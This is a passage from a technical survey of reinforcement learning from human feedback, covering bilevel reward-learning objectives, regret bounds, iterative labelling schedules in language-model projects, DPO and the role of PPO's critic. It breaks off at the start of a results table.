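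### A problem with two levels

The policy depends on the reward model because it maximises $R_\psi$. The reward model depends on the policy because the policy produces the behaviour that the oracle judges. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, and Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, write this as one optimisation problem nested inside another:

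$$\min_\psi\ \mathbb{E}_{\sigma^1,\sigma^2 \sim \pi_{\theta^*(\psi)}}\big[\ell_\psi(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y)\big], \qquad \theta^*(\psi) = \arg\max_\theta J_\psi(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_\psi$ is the cross-entropy loss on one answer, and $J_\psi$ is the expected return under $R_\psi$.

Plain alternation treats the answers in $\mathcal{D}$ as given and changes $\psi$ to fit them. But a change in $\psi$ also changes the best policy, and with it the pairs that future queries will contain. The full gradient has a term for each effect:

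$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\psi \ell_\psi\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\psi\, \nabla_\psi \log p_{\theta^*(\psi)}(\sigma^1,\sigma^2)\big]$$

where $p_{\theta^*(\psi)}$ is the probability that the policy produces this pair. The usual fit computes only the first term. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that this gives reward learning the wrong objective, and their algorithm, A-PARL, estimates the second term too. For that it needs to know how the best policy moves when $\psi$ changes. At the optimum $\nabla_\theta J_\psi = 0$, and differentiating this condition gives

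$$\nabla_\psi \theta^* = -\nabla^2_{\psi\theta} J_\psi\, \big(\nabla^2_\theta J_\psi\big)^{-1}$$

The matrix to invert has a row and a column for every policy weight, so it would have $10^{12}$ entries for a network with a million weights.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, so A-PARL approaches a stationary point, where small changes to $\psi$ no longer help. That point may not be the best reward model. The proof assumes exact derivatives, a unique best $\theta$ and an invertible matrix. The last assumption fails even for the softmax policy in the three-state example, because adding the same number to both logits leaves the policy unchanged, which makes the matrix singular. Shen and colleagues object more broadly that the return isn't a convex function of the policy, so this kind of gradient isn't well defined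 in general.

In tests with a synthetic oracle on Walker and two manipulation tasks, A-PARL learned faster than PEBBLE, needing up to 63% fewer samples. Each result is an average of five runs.

Leaving out the second term is less clearly a mistake. If the reward model can represent the true reward, and the oracle follows the Bradley-Terry formula, then the true reward gives the best predictions for every pair, so the policy affects which answers the agent sees but not which reward function fits them best. The second term matters more when the reward model cannot represent the true reward, because the best fit then depends on the data.

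The two-level objective can also favour a bad policy, because it measures how well the reward model predicts answers, not how much true reward the policy earns. Suppose the agent in the three-state example has an entropy bonus with $\alpha = 1$, and let $\Delta$ be the predicted reward of the M route minus that of the L route. The oracle always prefers M and labels identical runs a tie, which gives a loss of 0.69.

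| $\Delta$ | Runs through M | Pairs with different routes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 4% | 0.81 |
| −2 | 12% | 21% | 0.99 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1.2 | 77% | 36% | 0.54 |
| 4 | 98% | 4% | 0.67 |

Plain fitting raises $\Delta$ from any starting point, because every pair with different routes favours M. The full gradient stops at a $\Delta$ of about 1.2, since a more decisive policy would produce more ties. If $\Delta$ starts at −4, the full gradient pushes it further down. The policy then avoids M altogether, which removes the pairs that the reward model gets wrong. An upper-level objective based on the true return would prevent this, but in RLHF the agent can't observe that return.

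### Replacing the inner problem with a penalty

Shen and colleagues avoid second derivatives by letting $\psi$ and $\theta$ vary separately and penalising any policy that falls short of the best one for $R_\psi$:

$$\min_{\psi,\theta}\ L(\psi,\theta) + \lambda\Big(\max_{\theta'} J_\psi(\theta') - J_\psi(\theta)\Big)$$

$L$ is the average loss on pairs from $\pi_\theta$. If $L$ always lies between $-C/2$ and $C/2$, setting $\lambda = C/\delta$ ensures that the policy in an exact solution is within $\delta$ of optimal for $R_\psi$.

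Gradient descent on the penalty with respect to $\psi$ lowers the reward for what the best policy under $R_\psi$ would do and raises it for what the current policy does. If the reward model assigns too high a reward to a route that the agent hasn't tried, this term reduces the overestimate before the agent tries it. However, the term would also lower the reward for an untried route whose high reward was correct.

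*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) aims to make the reward model cautious in this way. Its method alternates between two steps. The first improves a language model's policy by selecting responses that the reward model scores highly, and the second takes a gradient step on a reward loss computed with the improved policy. In principle, a final policy can then maximise the resulting reward without a further penalty.

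Each step of Shen and colleagues' algorithm first finds a nearly optimal policy for the current reward, then updates $\psi$ and $\theta$. The algorithm needs a number of steps roughly proportional to $\lambda/\epsilon$ to bring the average squared gradient down to $\epsilon$. Halving the permitted gap $\delta$ therefore roughly doubles the number of steps. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and smooth functions, and again guarantees only a stationary point. The generic loop does not meet the requirement for a nearly optimal policy at each step, because it trains the policy for a limited time between refits of the reward model.

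On Atari with synthetic labels, the method scored higher than Christiano and colleagues' method on BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man. On Seaquest, it reached about the same final score with steadier training.

### Three learners at different speeds

These two analyses have no separate critic that learns alongside the policy. Two-timescale analysis does, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces it to work by Borkar in 1997 and by Konda and Tsitsiklis in 2000. The critic takes steps of size $\beta_t$ and the actor takes steps of size $\alpha_t$, with

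$$\frac{\alpha_t}{\beta_t} \to 0$$

For example, let the critic's step size be $\beta_t = t^{-0.6}$ and the actor's be $\alpha_t = t^{-0.9}$. After a million updates, the critic's step size is about 63 times the actor's. The policy then changes slowly enough for the critic to track it, so the actor can treat the critic's estimates as nearly correct for the current policy. Both step sizes must shrink fast enough for noise to average out, but slowly enough that the actor and critic don't stall before reaching a solution.

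The classical proof also requires the critic's features to include the directions $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ in which the actor can change, so that the critic's remaining error doesn't bias the actor's gradient. A separate neural critic generally lacks this property. Shrinking step sizes also conflict with Kaufmann and colleagues' advice to keep learning rates from shrinking to zero so that the agent can follow a changing reward.

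Recent theory relaxes some of these conditions. Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove convergence when successive transitions depend on each other, as they do in a real run. Their main application is a method for evaluating a policy with linear functions, not a full actor-critic algorithm. The critic also doesn't always have to learn faster than the actor. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) studies algorithms in which the actor learns faster. With a linear critic, these algorithms need about $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples to reach accuracy $\epsilon$, a rate that only single-timescale methods had achieved before.

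A reward model would be a third learner, and the natural extension is to make it the slowest, so that the policy is always close to optimal for the current $R_\psi$. Refits can still be frequent, but each must change the reward only slightly, and in practice early refits can change it a lot. The reward model also needs informative answers throughout, and a nearly deterministic policy stops producing them.

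Convergence proofs for three learners exist in related settings. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) sketches a proof for a SAC agent, a function that certifies the system's stability, and a multiplier that enforces the constraint. It treats SAC's actor and critic as one learner and relies on earlier work for their convergence. The critic-actor paper also has a three-timescale algorithm for constrained problems. Neither includes a reward model fitted to answers about the policy's behaviour, so these results don't cover the RLHF loop. Even a proof that covered it might only show that the three learners settle, as they do on the L route in the opening example.

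### Regret

Regret measures what the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. In Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, the agent runs two policies in each round $t$, and the oracle compares the resulting trajectories. If $J(\pi)$ is a policy's expected true return and $\pi^*$ is the best policy, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(J(\pi^*) - \frac{J(\pi_t^1) + J(\pi_t^2)}{2}\right)$$

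If the best policy earns 10 and the agent runs policies that earn 8 and 6, the round adds 3 to the regret, the average of the two shortfalls. An agent that never improves has regret proportional to the number of rounds, $T$. If regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, the average regret per round shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

The first guarantee of this kind came from Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent keeps probability distributions over the environment's transitions and rewards. For each comparison, it draws one possible environment and reward function, computes the best policy for that draw, and then repeats this to get a second policy. While the agent is uncertain, the two draws often differ and it explores. As answers accumulate, both draws increasingly lead to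 the best policy. The regret, averaged over the environments the agent considers possible at the start, eventually grows as

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $T$ counts steps instead of rounds. One of their tests, RiverSwim, has six states and two actions, for which the formula gives about $10\sqrt{T}$. In the units of the proof, a comparison can add at most 1 to the regret. With 50-step episodes, the formula would say nothing useful until about 10,000 comparisons, even if it held from the start. In simulations the method was competitive with one that sees the true rewards, so the bound is probably much too cautious for small problems.

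Pacchiano and colleagues replace the table of rewards with a score that is linear in $d$ known features of a trajectory, and use the Bradley-Terry model for the answers. When the agent knows the transition probabilities, regret grows roughly as $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$. According to the original paper, this bound has no factor for the number of states, although Kaufmann and colleagues' summary lists one. When the transitions are unknown, the bound has additional terms that grow with the numbers of states and actions.

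The factor $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/\sigma'$ over the possible score differences, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If scores can differ by up to 10, $\kappa$ is about 22,000. As in the earlier gamble, the oracle errs too rarely on a pair this far apart to reveal the size of the difference.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, go beyond tables and linear scores. They require only a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy, and they measure regret in probabilities of winning. Over $T$ rounds of $H$-step episodes, it is at most

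$$\tilde{O}\Big(\sqrt{d_P H T \log N_P} + \sqrt{d_F T \log N_F}\Big)$$

where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. $N_P$ and $N_F$ measure how many different transition and preference functions the agent has to consider. $d_P$ and $d_F$ are their Eluder dimensions, roughly the number of times an observation can still surprise an agent that has fitted all the earlier ones. For linear functions this is close to the number of features. For a network flexible enough to give any reward to any unseen state, it could be as large as the number of states.

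In the linear case, Chen and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better than theirs. Their upper and lower bounds match in the number of rounds and features but differ by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. The algorithm is computationally inefficient because it has to search over policies that may depend on the whole history of an episode.

| Method | Central assumption | How the generic loop with neural networks breaks it |
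|---|---|---|
| Novoseller and colleagues | a finite table of states, and preference probabilities linear in the reward difference | it uses networks and a logistic formula |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | a true score linear in known features, and a search over all policies | it learns its own features and improves one policy by gradient steps |
| Chen and colleagues | true functions inside known classes of limited complexity, and planned exploration | its networks may have no useful complexity limit, and it doesn't plan its exploration |

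All three proofs assume that the model class contains the true reward function. Flexible networks make this more plausible when the reward depends only on the current state and action, but they don't help if people's preferences depend on what happened earlier in a run.

### How uncertainty chooses the comparison

Pacchiano and colleagues' argument shows what planned exploration does. Each comparison has a feature difference $x$, and the matrix $V = I + \sum x x^\top$ records the comparisons made so far (with the regularisation set to 1). The uncertainty about a new pair of policies is

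$$u(\pi^1,\pi^2) = \sqrt{x^\top V^{-1} x}, \qquad x = \phi(\pi^1) - \phi(\pi^2)$$

where $\phi(\pi)$ is the policy's average feature vector. The agent first keeps every policy that could still be the best, meaning that its estimated disadvantage against any rival is at most $\gamma u$. Here $\gamma$ sets how cautious the agent is and is not the discount factor. From these candidates it runs the pair with the largest $u$.

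Take the three-state example with the extra route through N, and give each route its own unknown score. Suppose the agent has compared L and M nine times and estimates their scores at −1 and 1. It has never tried N, whose estimate is still 0. The uncertainty is 0.32 for L against M, and 1.24 for N against either of them. With $\gamma = 2$:

- L trails M by 2, which is more than $2 \times 0.32$, so the agent drops L.
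- N trails M by 1, which is less than $2 \times 1.24$, so N could still be the best.

The agent therefore compares M with N. After nine such comparisons, the uncertainty falls to 0.32, and the agent drops N if N trails M by more than 0.64.

The regret bound follows from the same rule. Suppose $\gamma$ is large enough that the estimates are wrong by at most $\gamma u$. The best policy then always stays among the candidates. Any candidate $\pi$ has an estimated disadvantage of at most $\gamma u(\pi^*,\pi)$, and the estimate may be wrong by the same amount, so

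$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le 2\gamma\, u(\pi^*,\pi) \le 2\gamma\, u(\pi_t^1,\pi_t^2)$$

The last step holds because the agent picked the most uncertain pair. The agent can fall far short of the best policy in a round only if that round's comparison was uncertain, and it learns a lot from an uncertain comparison. With $d$ features, the squared uncertainties over $T$ rounds add up to only about $d\log T$. The uncertainties then add up to at most about $\sqrt{dT\log T}$, which gives the $\sqrt{T}$ in the bound.

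The proof uses a $\gamma$ much larger than 2. In this example it would exceed 100, so the agent would need thousands of comparisons before dropping any route.

This rule differs from both kinds of query selection that practical systems use. Disagreement sampling also targets uncertainty, but it might select queries about L long after L has been ruled out as the best option. Querying only recent behaviour avoids that waste but would miss N, which the policy hasn't visited. Using the candidate set avoids both problems, but no one can list every plausible policy for a robot controlled by a neural network.

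Randomness can replace some of this planning. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a method by Wu and Sun (2024) that adds noise to the learned reward, computes a policy for the noisy version, and queries the oracle only when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The number of queries grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, and the regret includes a term $\epsilon T\sqrt{d}$, so halving that term takes about four times as many queries. The proof still assumes linear rewards and transitions.

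### Are preferences harder to learn from than rewards?

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) argues that learning from preferences is mostly no harder than standard reinforcement learning. When the preferences come from an underlying reward function, the paper converts comparisons into approximate rewards and passes them to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. If that algorithm tolerates small reward errors, its guarantee carries over with little or no overhead. The paper also proves impossibility results that separate the two problems.

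This reduction explains why many preference-based proofs resemble proofs for ordinary reinforcement learning, but it can't add a guarantee that the underlying algorithm lacks. SAC and PPO with neural networks have no general guarantee of finding the best policy, even when they receive the true reward.

More recent theory keeps many of the same assumptions. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) studies posterior sampling, the approach of Novoseller and colleagues, for general function classes. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) studies how well a policy trained on a limited set of prompts generalizes. It still assumes a linear reward with the true parameters inside the class, and it leaves out learning that reward from preferences.

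## How often is the loop repeated when the policy is a language model?

Developers repeat the loop much less often with language models than researchers do with robots or Atari games. Ibarz and colleagues refitted their reward model in each of 500 passes, whereas the best-known language-model projects refitted theirs once, about once a week, or around twenty times in a run, depending on the project. Each pass costs far more with a language model. The policy also writes competent text before RLHF begins, so the first answers the oracle sees are much closer to good behaviour than a robot's random movements are.

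### Tokens, answers and one reward

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the Markov decision process that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and each action adds one token. Transitions are deterministic, because the next state is always the old text plus the new token. The reward model usually scores only the finished answer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) sets the discount factor to 1, so the reward is not reduced for coming at the end of a long answer.

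Since the environment is fully predictable, researchers can also treat the whole answer as a single action. The model gets a prompt, gives an answer and receives one reward, and the episode ends. A problem with only one decision per episode is called a bandit problem, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its system this way. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are nearly $10^{113}$ possible answers of 24 tokens, but the policy can still choose among them because it builds each answer one token at a time.

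Comparisons are cleaner with language models than with robots because both answers respond to the same prompt, so neither can win by starting from a better position. But the labels never compare answers to different prompts. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding any amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt $x$ to the reward leaves every predicted preference unchanged. This is harmless because the policy doesn't choose its prompts. A bigger drawback is that the reward model gives one score to the whole answer, whereas a robot's reward model can divide a segment's total among its steps. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a method that uses the reward model's attention weights to spread the score over the tokens.

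### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Most of these systems penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model that RLHF started from. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, train the policy on

$$R(x,y) = R_\psi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

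The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The logarithm for an answer is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so the system can apply the penalty token by token, as Ouyang and colleagues do. Suppose the policy gives the first token a probability of 0.6, the reference gives it 0.3, and both give each remaining token the same probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for the first token is $0.1 \ln(0.6/0.3) \approx 0.07$, and the other tokens add nothing. If the reward model scores the finished answer at 1, the total reward after subtracting the penalty is about 0.93.

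Ziegler and colleagues also give the best possible policy under this reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R_\psi(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the reference model gives an answer 1% of the time and that answer scores one point more than every alternative, the best policy gives it 7% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and more than 99% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

The penalty keeps answers varied, much like SAC's entropy bonus. It is also meant to stop the policy from writing text unlike anything the reward model was trained on. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on writing style, the penalty was also part of the task, because the labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent.

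That last protection matters most when the reward model is frozen. All the labelled answers then come from models near the reference, and there are no later labels to correct wrong scores on answers further away. If labelling continues on answers from the latest policy, the region where the reward model is reliable moves with the policy, so distance from the original model is a poorer guide to where the scores are likely to be wrong.

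Practice fits this reasoning only partly. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) refreshed Anthropic's models about once a week and set $\beta$ to 0.001. The divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was typically below 0.1, and a difference of 0.1 moves a predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%. They suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. But this was their general setting, so it doesn't show that the refreshes made the penalty redundant. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, also describes weekly labelling, but with $\beta$ between 0.005 and 0.01. Meta's researchers found that the penalty helped stabilize training and prevent exploits. Even with weekly labels, the reward model stays fixed during each round of PPO.

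### The three-step recipe is one pass

The usual account of RLHF for language models comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions:

1. People write example answers, and the model learns to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. Labellers rank the model's answers, and a reward model learns from the rankings.
3. PPO trains the policy on the reward model.

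Supervised fine-tuning replaces the generic algorithm's initial random behaviour. The second step of the recipe corresponds to lines 4 to 6 and the third to lines 7 to 9, so the recipe runs the loop once. Ouyang and colleagues note that the last two steps can be repeated, but most of their comparisons came from supervised models and some from policies trained with PPO.

This was enough for a large improvement. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. They ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so a single ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons. The experiment didn't measure how much the model would have gained from more passes.

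### From continuous labelling to weekly rounds

Ziegler and colleagues' earlier project had repeated the loop more often. They trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles and Reddit posts. In the online version, people labelled the current policy's answers throughout a run of two million answers. The researchers trained the reward model once before the run and 19 more times during it. They scheduled three quarters of the labels collected during training for the first half of the run. In the offline version, people labelled only the original model's answers.

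Fresh labels made no difference to style. The online and offline models for positive sentiment, trained on 5,000 labels each, won equally often against each other. When the summarisation models had 60,000 labels each, evaluators preferred the online model 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) The results are noisy, since a Reddit model with 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons with one trained on 30,000. Still, it makes sense that summarising benefits more, because the policy has to move further from the original model.

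Fresh labels didn't stop the online summarisation models from mostly copying whole sentences from the source, yet evaluators preferred their summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Continuous labelling made this harder to catch, because a poor labeller's answers could reach the reward model before anyone noticed. A bug in any part of the system could also break the whole run. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches instead.

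Stiennon and colleagues followed this advice, alternating between sending large batches of comparisons to labellers and retraining on all the labels so far. They released about 65,000 comparisons in total. They call this setting "offline", although later batches included answers from the current policy. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The researchers changed their procedures during the project, so their results don't isolate the effect of repeating the loop.

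Bai and colleagues tested repetition more carefully. Each week, they collected labels on their latest models' answers, added them to the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies. RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so they showed labellers answers from several model snapshots at once.

Labellers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained only on the original data, but the newer models also had about 20% more data and better settings. To control for this, the researchers trained two more 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the original dataset. The other used about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: the original dataset, the weekly rounds, and pairs of answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several. Labellers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good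 evidence from real people that newer answers make better training data, although it compares only one pair of runs and doesn't separate the effect of the weekly labels from that of the pre-selected answers.

Meta's Llama 2 project collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and produced five successive versions of the chat model. Before Meta trained each new version, labellers compared answers from the latest one.

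Up to the fourth version, the researchers used rejection sampling rather than PPO. The model wrote several answers to each prompt and learned to imitate the one the reward model scored highest. After that, the researchers also ran PPO, starting from the model trained by rejection sampling. A PPO iteration took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so a run of 200 to 400 iterations lasted 18 to 37 hours.

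Compute is one reason for working in large batches. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) calls this approach "iterative RLHF" to distinguish it from updating the policy after every comparison. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes even repeated rounds as effective but expensive and slow.

### What to keep between rounds

These projects made different choices about what to carry from one round to the next:

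| Project | Labels used to fit the reward model | Where the policy starts after a refit |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, online | all so far | current policy |
| Stiennon and colleagues | all so far | supervised model |
| Bai and colleagues | all so far | initial model |
| *Llama 2* | all so far, plus public datasets | base model |

Wolf and colleagues compared such choices in their four-round experiment, where keeping all the labels and restarting the policy worked best. But by the last round, keeping all the labels gives the reward model four times as many as using only the latest ones. When the researchers sampled labels from every round and kept the total constant, the reward model did only slightly better than with the latest labels alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having more labels, and less from including labels of older behaviour.

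They also tried carrying over the reward models themselves. When each reward model had 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or weights from all rounds was little better than using only the latest model. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as keeping all the labels.

For the policy, they tested a compromise between restarting and continuing. If $\theta_k^0$ are the weights at the start of round $k$ and $\theta_k$ those at the end, the next round starts from

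$$\theta_{k+1}^0 = (1-\eta)\,\theta_k^0 + \eta\,\theta_k$$

With $\eta = 1$, training continues from the latest policy, and smaller values undo part of the last round. With smaller values, the policy improved steadily but didn't catch up with a full restart in four rounds, and runs that had badly overoptimised did not recover. Wolf and colleagues used small models and a synthetic oracle, but Bai and colleagues had also chosen to keep all the labels and restart.

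*Llama 2* reports that the third version of its policy, trained only on answers from the second, became worse at rhyming in poems. Adding back the best answers from all earlier versions fixed the problem. Old data can therefore be useful for training the policy as well as the reward model.

### Updating both models as answers arrive

A newer approach brings back continuous updates. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, update both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, compared four procedures using a language model with nine billion parameters:

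- The offline version collects all labels on the initial model's answers and then makes one pass.
- The periodic version starts a new round every 25,600 labels and retrains both models from their initial weights.
- The online version makes small updates to both models after every 64 labels.
- The exploring version also chooses its queries. It writes 16 answers to each prompt and asks about the pair on which 100 small reward networks disagree most.

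The exploring version needed fewer than 20,000 labels, or about 310 updates, to match the offline version trained on 200,000 labels. Disagreement sampling had mixed results on robots, but here every candidate comes from the current policy.

Earlier online methods tended to collapse after a while. To prevent this, Asghari and colleagues changed how strongly each comparison affects the policy. If the reward model gives an answer a probability $p$ of beating another, the update to that answer's log-probability has a weight of

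$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

Without $\epsilon$, a pair with $p = 0.8$ pushes the better answer up with a weight of 0.3 and the worse one down with the same weight. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the weights become 0.35 and −0.25. Adding $\epsilon$ slightly favours whatever the policy writes, which prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate. The KL penalty also differs in using a moving average of the policy's weights as its reference, so it limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually go.

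Asghari and colleagues' policies kept improving when training continued from the latest weights, unlike Wolf and colleagues'. More frequent corrections may explain this, though the algorithms and model sizes also differ. A large reward model that followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly supplied all the labels and also judged the results, so the tenfold saving in labels may be smaller with real people. Asghari and colleagues also predict a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this prediction extends the offline curve from 200,000 labels to a billion.

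Theorists study an even tighter loop. In one method that *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the policy answers one prompt twice, the oracle picks an answer, and the agent refits the reward model by minimising

$$L(\psi) - \alpha J^*(\psi)$$

Here $L$ is the usual loss on all labels so far, and $J^*$ is the highest value any policy could reach under that reward model, including the KL penalty. The calculation measures rewards relative to a fixed policy, so adding a constant to every reward has no effect. Among reward models that fit the labels about equally well, the method selects one that gives some answer a very high reward, and the next policy then tries that answer. The reward and policy steps can merge into one policy update.

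### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The unknown $c(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that the oracle prefers $y^1$ to $y^2$ in terms of the policy alone:

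$$P_\theta(y^1 \succ y^2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\left[\log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y^1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^1 \mid x)} - \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y^2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^2 \mid x)}\right]\right)}$$

Training then adjusts $\theta$ to make the labels likely, just as reward learning adjusts $\psi$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy predicts a 73% preference for one answer over another if it has raised the odds of that answer against the other by a factor of about 22,000. For two answers of 100 tokens each, this requires raising each token's probability by only about 5% in the first answer and lowering it by about 5% in the second.

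DPO is appealing because it is simple, with no separate reward model and no PPO run. But according to *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), DPO needs a ready-made set of comparisons, and online versions generate new answers during training to deal with distribution shift. Someone or something then has to judge those answers, so the outer loop returns. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) gives open-source developers a guide to this kind of repeated training.

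The main argument for keeping a reward model is that it can score answers the oracle hasn't labeled. In Asghari and colleagues' online system, the oracle compares two of the 16 answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks further pairs from all 16 for the policy to learn from. It also scores answers to a second, unlabeled batch of prompts. The versions they tried without a reward model improved on offline RLHF but fell well short of this system. Asghari's team put more work into the system with the reward model, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Kaufmann and colleagues add that researchers can test a separate reward model on its own before training a policy on it.

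Some tasks need neither a reward model nor an oracle. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on tasks whose results can be checked, such as a maths problem with a known answer. The reward doesn't change during training, so there is nothing to refit. But a program can't check whether an explanation is clear or a reply is tactful. Lambert treats preference training, which includes RLHF, as the stage for style and other qualities that are hard to measure. Modern training combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning and verifiable rewards.

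Today's leading developers mostly don't publish how often they repeat the loop. Lambert, in an edition dated November 2026, writes that large technology companies often keep the most advanced research hidden. The Claude and Llama 2 projects published their weekly schedules, but *RLHF Workflow* notes that neither project released all its data and training details. Those schedules date from 2022 and 2023, so they may not describe how companies train their current models.

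## Do language models trained this way need a critic or a replay buffer?

A language model can learn from a reward model without a critic or a replay buffer. PPO, which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, has a critic but no replay buffer, and many newer systems have dropped the critic too. Both still have advantages, mainly when answers are long or take a lot of compute to generate.

### What PPO's critic does

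PPO's critic, $V_\varphi(s_t)$, takes the prompt and the text written so far and predicts the score that the reward model will give the finished answer. If a token raises the prediction, it gets credit, and if it lowers the prediction, it gets blame. The error $e_t$ is the token's reward $r_t$ plus the change in the prediction. With a discount factor of 1, generalised advantage estimation reduces to

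$$\hat{A}_t = e_t + \lambda\, e_{t+1} + \lambda^2 e_{t+2} + \ldots$$

Apart from the KL penalty, $r_t$ is 0 at every token except the last, where it equals the reward model's score. $V_\varphi$ is 0 after the answer ends.

Suppose an answer has three tokens and gets a score of 0. The critic predicts 0.5 from the prompt alone, 0.6 after the first token and 0.2 after the second.

| Token | Error $e_t$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 0.95$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ |
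|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.46 | −0.50 |
| Second | −0.4 | −0.40 | −0.59 | −0.60 |
| Third | −0.2 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The second token has the most negative advantage at every setting of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, each advantage is the final score minus the critic's prediction just before that token, so the critic serves only as a baseline. At lower values, the advantage also depends on the critic's later predictions.

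This credit assignment takes a lot of memory. As Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Back to Basics*, PPO typically needs four models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. The critic is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It also needs memory for its gradients and optimiser, because it keeps learning. In a common setup, a model in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter and a fixed one about 2. Four models with 7 billion parameters each would then take about 250 gigabytes, including 112 for the critic. According to a practical guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), dropping the critic saves close to half the run's memory.

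### Using other answers as the baseline

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that PPO's critic is meant to reduce noise in the policy's updates, which is mostly not a problem for language models. The critic also biases the updates when its predictions are wrong. That can be worthwhile for a robot whose policy starts at random, but a pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are less noisy to begin with.

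They therefore treated the whole answer as one action and used REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. Its update follows

$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where the baseline $b$ is the average reward so far in training. They also tested REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which generates several answers to each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one.

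The rewards in these experiments came from learned reward models. The policies had about 7 billion parameters and learned to summarise Reddit posts or to answer as a chat assistant. GPT-4 then compared their answers with reference answers, which gave these win rates in percent:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Chat, Pythia | Chat, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
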